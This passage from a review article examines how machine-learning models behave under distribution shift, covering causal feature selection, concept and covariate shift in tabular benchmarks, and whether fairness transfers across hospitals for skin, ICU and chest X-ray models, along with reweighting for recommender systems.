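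A causal feature can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt cite research suggesting that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. The effect may depend on something else, such as the supply of good teachers, and a theorem that assumes all causes are recorded would apply only if that variable were recorded too. Even a constant effect can appear to change when a cause is examined alone, because other causes may become more common or correlate differently with that cause.

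Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt should have checked that the causal features were stable before using them. They argue that the experiments showed that the assumptions of causal theory failed, and did not test whether causal predictors generalise better. Nastl and Hardt draw a similar conclusion about the assumptions, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. However, an analyst preparing a model for an unknown hospital cannot check in advance which relations will hold there. If experts with access to published research pick features that turn out to be unstable, choosing features by causal reasoning is unreliable in practice, even though the theorem is correct.

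A third explanation is that non-causal features carry information about unrecorded causes. Suppose, as in the cancer example, that two hospitals do not record whether patients received treatment. Among patients at the same stage of disease, 90% of the treated and 50% of the untreated survive. One hospital treats 80% of these patients and the other treats 20%. At both hospitals, 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients have a high income, and income affects survival only through treatment.

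| Patients | Survival at first hospital | Survival at second hospital | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| High income | 89% | 78% | 11 points |
| Low income | 62% | 51% | 11 points |

If a model ignores income, survival among patients who look identical in its data differs by 24 points between the hospitals. Including income cuts the difference to 11 points, because the hospitals' different shares of high-income patients account for much of the gap. The benefit depends on income and treatment being linked in the same way at both hospitals. If the second hospital treated patients regardless of income, high income would no longer indicate better survival there.

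In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues develop this explanation into a theory. They consider a hidden confounder that affects both the inputs and the outcome and whose distribution changes between environments. They call a feature informative if it is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome but still helps to predict it once the other inputs are known. In their analysis, adding such a feature makes the inputs more informative about the outcome within each environment and makes them differ more between environments. However, once the inputs are known, knowing the environment adds less information about the outcome. Part of the concept shift thus becomes a covariate shift, as it does when income is included in the hospital example.

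Their experiments use the three feature sets from Nastl and Hardt. The table gives percentage accuracy in new domains. XGBoost is a form of gradient boosting, and VREx penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Plain neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
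| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Adding the arguably causal features improved the accuracy of all five methods. Adding the remaining features made less difference, helping two methods and lowering the accuracy of the other three by 0.5 to 1.2 points. All five methods were least accurate with only the causal features. XGBoost's accuracy fell by 11.3 points between the original and new domains with causal features, and by 8.2 points with all features. With all features, XGBoost also beat both IRM and VREx by more than 12 points in new domains.

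The same pattern appears in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), which favours causal selection. The paper introduces a model that uses only direct causes and proves that this model is optimal in the worst case. However, a version with all variables performed even better and beat the competing methods in most comparisons. The paper suggests that the non-causal variables may contain information that the causal ones do not fully capture.

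### Which kind of shift is more common

The proofs for independence-based reweighting assume covariate shift, so their practical value depends on how much of a model's extra error in a new place comes from this kind of shift. An analyst with labelled records from both places can estimate this share. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20% in the state where it was trained and 30% in another state. If the analyst reweights the first state's records to match the second state's inputs and the error rate on them is 22%, covariate shift accounts for two points of the increase and a change in P(Y|X) accounts for the other eight.

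*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), provides the most direct evidence on this. Its co-authors include Peng Cui, a founder of stable learning. They studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets using about 86,000 model configurations, and built a testbed called WhyShift from the results. The most common shifts were changes in P(Y|X). They also warn that earlier benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift, and that findings about which algorithm works best may not hold when P(Y|X) changes. Five datasets are a small sample, but the changing relations that Machlanski and colleagues point out in the census data are consistent with these results.

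Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023) reached a compatible result in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift with TableShift*, which compares ordinary and specialised methods on 15 tasks. The loss of accuracy in a new domain was strongly related to changes in P(Y), as in the WeChat data. Both covariate shift and concept shift can change P(Y). Older users might like handbags less because fewer of them have the recorded characteristics of handbag buyers, which is covariate shift, or because they are less interested than younger users with the same recorded characteristics, which is concept shift.

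Gardner and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy in the original domain tended to have higher accuracy in the new one. Methods designed for robustness could reduce the difference in accuracy between domains, but they lowered accuracy in the original domain. A smaller difference is of little use if it comes from this loss, as it did with the causal model for hospital mortality.

If concept shift causes most of the loss, a guarantee for covariate shift covers only the smaller part of the problem, and ordinary training may already handle much of that part. Nastl and Hardt note that if domains differ only in how common each combination of inputs is, the best possible classifier for one domain is also the best for every other. They argue that gradient boosting often comes close to this classifier on tables with relatively few features. Reweighting then helps little, unless the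 model is too simple or the new domain has many cases that were rare in training. The developers' tests on house prices and WeChat users used linear or logistic regression, so they fit the first exception.

Concept shift can also occur because the records lack a variable, such as treatment in the hospital example. No set of weights on the existing columns can replace the missing one, so collecting it may help more than a better training algorithm. WhyShift can help by identifying the regions of the input space where P(Y|X) changes most, which shows an analyst where to look for a missing variable or collect new outcomes.

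### Tabular foundation models

Gradient boosting now competes with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many tables. An analyst gives such a model labelled examples from a new table along with the cases to predict, and it uses the examples to make predictions without further training.

Tabular foundation models transfer surprisingly well between unrelated tables. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a network on images of handwritten digits stored as a table, and it predicted California house prices well. Another network, trained only on a table about colleges, nearly matched random forests, a standard method based on decision trees, across 72 classification and 35 regression datasets. The number of different prediction tasks used in training mattered much more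 than the number of rows in the table.

This is different from coping with a distribution shift. The network that predicted house prices received labelled examples of Californian houses, whereas a model moved to a new hospital has labelled examples only from the old one. Shaheen and colleagues argue that models like the house-price network work largely by finding relevant examples among those supplied and combining their labels. As evidence, they report that a model's accuracy is strongly linked to its ability to retrieve data points from the supplied examples.

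If this account is right, a tabular foundation model should still predict well under covariate shift as long as the old records contain enough cases like the new ones. Under concept shift, it would retrieve similar patients from the old hospital and reproduce outcomes that no longer apply. Adding a few recent patients from the new hospital to its examples might let it adapt without retraining. But those patients' outcomes must already be known, so it could adapt only after the shift had happened.

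## Evidence from clinical and online systems

The tests on tabular records mostly measured average accuracy in a new place. A hospital also needs to know whether a model that works equally well for young and old patients at one site will do so at another. Researchers have tested this with skin photographs, intensive-care records and chest X-rays. These tests concern fair and debiased learning, whereas the survival models tested across patient groups used independence-based reweighting.

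### A skin model that was fair at home

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and the patient's age and sex. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They tested it on other cases from the same service, on 1,843 cases from Colombia, and on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct condition was among the model's top three predictions.

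| Age | US service | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |

The largest gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point in the US, 13 in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand, and nothing in the US data indicated that it would be larger elsewhere.

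To find the cause, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph in which age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. They then tested whether the site had a direct effect on each variable:

1. List the variable's direct causes in the graph.
2. Weight the cases so that these causes have the same distribution at both sites.
3. Compare the weighted averages of the variable. If they differ, the site affects the variable directly.

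This is propensity weighting with the site in place of the treatment, so if a condition is more common in Colombia only because patients there are older, the difference does not count as a direct effect of the site.

Every variable in the graph had a different distribution in the US and Colombian data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US. Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency. The photographs differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a common harmless growth, typically had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US.

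Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift. The theorems that link equalised odds to robustness assume that the inputs keep the same distribution within each combination of group and outcome, but here that distribution changed. More varied training data did not help much either. Adding the Australian and New Zealand cases reduced the age gap in Colombia only from 11.5 to 11.4 points, counting just the model's first guess.

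### A correction that backfired

The second case was set in the intensive-care units of a Boston hospital. The model used records from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the stay would exceed three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units in the same hospital.

Accuracy differed between age groups by up to 7 points in both the general and the cardiac units, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones. Adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups almost eliminated the violation of equalised odds in the general units and reduced the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, it raised the violation from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points.

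A correction that removes an age bias in one hospital unit can create one in another. As an invented example, suppose that older patients in the general units get risk scores 10 points higher than younger patients with the same outcome, because doctors give them more drugs. The correction raises the threshold for older patients from 50 to 60. In the cardiac units, everyone gets these drugs, so the scores don't differ by age. With the corrected threshold, an older patient there with a score of 55 counts as low-risk, while a younger patient with the same score counts as high-risk.

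The tests showed that age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments differed between the units. There was no further significant difference in test results or length of stay, but this does not show that those relations were stable, because the method compares only averages and can miss other changes. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the reason for admission, which was not in the model, caused most of the differences.

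Existing remedies mostly assume that only one thing changes. Methods that correct for a change in disease prevalence assume that the disease still looks the same. Another approach keeps only inputs that meet the conditions for fairness to transfer, but no input qualifies under these compound shifts, so the model can only make the same prediction for everyone. Fine-tuning needs labelled cases from the new site and produces a separate model for each hospital. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, and first running the model there without letting it influence care.

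Their diagnosis depends on the assumed causal graph, which they describe as purely illustrative. In the skin example, they treat the recorded label as the patient's true condition, which causes what the photograph shows. If the label is instead a clinician's reading of the photograph, then the photograph causes the label, and the tests should control for different variables. A different graph could therefore change the explanation for the growing age gap, but not the finding that it grew.

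### Chest X-rays from six collections

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the same question on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They used six public collections of chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford, Bethesda (two collections), Alicante and Hanoi, each containing 6,354 to 357,167 images. On the Boston images alone, they trained 3,456 models, covering four diagnoses, four demographic attributes and six training methods with various settings.

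In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model encoded a patient's age, race or sex by freezing its features and training a simple classifier to predict the attribute from them. The features contained a lot of demographic information. After ordinary training on the Stanford X-rays, the classifier could predict sex from the model's features with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

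Yang and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often a model missed disease. This difference reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to be less fair. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 across the five combinations of diagnosis and attribute for which the main text gives figures.

Corrections worked well on new images from Boston. In detecting an enlarged heart, ERM models had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap with a similar overall AUC. DANN trains a second network to predict an attribute, such as age, from the features, and trains the features to make that prediction inaccurate. In recognising a normal X-ray, however, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in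 calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate on images from the other collections, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less well. The two were negatively correlated for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and only weakly positively correlated for three. The correlation was 0.98 for fairness across age groups in diagnosing fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for fairness across combined sex and race groups in diagnosing a collapsed lung.

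### Why the fairest model at home may not be the fairest elsewhere

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new site into parts:

gap at new site = gap at home + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

Correcting a model at home reduces only the first term, the gap between groups at home. One model trained at Stanford missed disease in men and women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A model with a gap of 3 points at home and equal changes in both groups would have had a slightly smaller gap in Boston. Choosing the model with the smallest home gap from many candidates also favours models whose errors were balanced in the home data by chance.

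Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the source it was trained on. They applied the rules in 42 settings, each combining a different external dataset, diagnosis and attribute, and compared each choice with the model that was fairest on the external data. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the attribute gave smaller external fairness gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the training source. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes information about the attribute from the features, did best. This makes sense if the gaps arise from associations with age or race that change between hospitals, because a model that barely encodes these attributes is less able to rely on those associations.

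The evidence for this rule is weaker than its published p-values suggest. One of them, about 10⁻⁹⁴, is too small for a comparison of 42 settings with 42 others and appears to come from treating 1,000 resampled averages as separate observations. The settings also share models and images, so they provide less information than 42 independent tests would.

### Disputes about removing demographic information

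Later evidence is mixed on whether weaker encoding makes a model fairer. Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, attached different prediction layers to a large pretrained X-ray network. Its early layers encoded race most weakly, yet models built on them had the largest performance gaps between groups. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that underdiagnosis gaps between age groups narrowed when they erased the demographic information a linear classifier could detect. Both studies tested models at the hospital that supplied the training data, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding about new sites.

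Parikh and colleagues argue that it matters whether features have the same distribution in every group (demographic parity) or only among people with the same outcome (equalised odds), as it does for Veitch and colleagues' penalties for text. To compare the two criteria, they removed half of the positive cases from one group, making the outcome less common there.

| Data | Measure | ERM | Same features in every group | Same features within each outcome |
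|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census records | AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Dutch census records | Violation of equalised odds | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Violation of equalised odds | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the census records, making the features the same in every group introduced a bias that had barely existed before. On the X-rays it helped somewhat, but the features were still far from identical across groups, and a classifier could recover the patient's sex from them with an AUC of 0.62. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods also removed only part of the group information. This could explain why DANN did well in Yang and colleagues' study, even though it aims for the kind of independence that theory recommends less often for diagnosis.

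Parikh and colleagues made the outcome more or less common in one group, and independence within each outcome still held, as Asiaee and Aryan's proof predicts. But they simulated this shift and kept everything else fixed, whereas real hospitals differ in several ways at once. Independence within each outcome can also hide real differences. If women with a disease tend to have it more severely than men, the method must give the same features to patients whose disease differs in severity.

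Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove when removing group information can be worthwhile. Removal has an effect only if ordinary training would have encoded the information, which in their idealised setting happens only if the information helps to predict the label in the training data. Removal is harmless only if the information does not help to predict the label in the test data. Both conditions can hold only if the training and test distributions differ. A developer who removes group information is therefore assuming that its association with the label will disappear at a new hospital, and cannot check this without data from there.

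### Adding data and retraining

Collecting more data instead does not reliably help every group. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 patients, then added 1,000 from another hospital. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost all reduced it for patients in the "other" category. At another, additions improved overall accuracy but sometimes made predictions much worse for Black patients.

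Neither a hospital's share of patients from the group in question nor their similarity to the target hospital's patients predicted how much adding that hospital's data would help. Accuracy depended more on whether a model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in that group. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining extra data with recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed frequencies but requires outcome data from the target hospital.

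*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* uses data from US Veterans Health Administration patients to test a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. Retraining the model raised its AUC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with previous opioid exposure and those with severe additional illnesses.

Moving a model to a new site does not always make it less fair. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), a model that outlines the heart on MRI scans had no significant bias on an external dataset, even without bias correction. The researchers had expected the shift to worsen its performance.

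### Stable learning for recommendations

Online services get feedback faster than hospitals, because users respond to recommendations within minutes and the service records their responses. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning*, written mostly by researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, applies reweighting to a network that represents each of a user's several interests as a list of numbers. If the service often shows dog and cat videos together, its records will link the two interests. The network may then recommend cat videos because of a user's interest in dogs, and these recommendations will fail when the service changes what it shows.

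The paper's method, DESMIL, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure the dependence between a user's interests. HSIC is zero only when two variables are independent. Like StableNet, DESMIL alternates between updating the network and adjusting the example weights to reduce this dependence.

DESMIL's reweighting differs from the reweighting in the theorems. It multiplies all of an example's interest vectors by that example's weight, then minimises the dependence between them. Under the printed formula, a weight of zero always removes this dependence completely, because vectors of zeros do not depend on each other. In practice, most weights on the book data stayed between 0.8 and 1.0, and some fell to nearly zero. The method thus gives less weight to examples with strongly dependent interests instead of making interests independent across the data.

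The next table shows recall, the percentage of a user's later choices that were among 50 recommended items. ComiRec is a similar multi-interest network without weights, and the first column shows the results of recommending the most popular items to everyone.

| Dataset | Most popular items | ComiRec | DESMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 2.4 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| Amazon films and TV | 6.6 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
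| Amazon CDs and vinyl | 1.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Records from a mobile app | 1.8 | 11.5 | 12.9 |

The app dataset covers 5.9 million users and 104 million actions. These tests split the data by user, not by time, so the training and test distributions were similar, and the gains do not show that DESMIL handles distribution shift better. DESMIL also outperformed ComiRec when the researchers trained the networks on the first half of each user's history and tested them on later choices. That test is closer to actual use, but all of these tests replayed stored records, and the paper reports no live test.

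### Popularity bias and live tests

An offline replay can mislead because the records contain only responses to items that the old system showed. Suppose two films would each appeal to 20% of users, but the service shows film A to 10,000 users and film B to 100 users with the same tastes. The records will contain 2,000 likes for A and 20 for B. A recommender trained on these counts will favour A, which gives A still more likes, an effect called popularity bias.

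Propensity weighting can correct this by dividing each like by the probability that the service showed the film. Each like for B then counts 100 times as much as one for A, which makes the estimates for the two films equal. The estimate for B is noisy, since chance could easily have produced 16 or 24 likes instead of 20.

This correction may score poorly in a replay of unweighted records even when it is right. If a tenth of the records are used as test data, they contain about 200 likes for A and 2 for B. A system that recommends only A would find 99% of the recorded likes, while one that recommends only B would find 1%, even though users would enjoy both films equally. Weighting the test data in the same way can correct this, but only if the exposure probabilities are accurate.

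A live randomised test avoids the problem by assigning some users to the new recommender and others to the old one. However, if the new recommender raises the share of users who click from 10% to 10.1%, the test needs about 1.4 million users in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A large app could run such a test, but a hospital network would struggle to enrol that many patients.

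### Archived cases and missing comparison groups

The clinical studies are also replays, comparing models on the same archived cases. This is a fair way to compare the models' errors, but no doctor acted on the predictions, so the studies cannot show whether a fairer model would have led to fairer treatment. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require tests of clinical AI models on outside data, and they recommend continuous monitoring of performance for each group after deployment. Monitoring can reveal that a performance gap has grown, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether a different training method would have prevented this.

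Schrouff and colleagues presented two applications in which fairness failed to transfer, and Yang and colleagues chose their diagnoses partly because the gaps between groups were large in the Boston data. These studies therefore show that fairness can fail to transfer between sites, but they do not measure how often it does. The X-ray studies by Yang, Gupta, Askari, Parikh and their colleagues all used the Boston collection, the Stanford collection or both, so their results depend heavily on the patients and equipment of two American hospitals.
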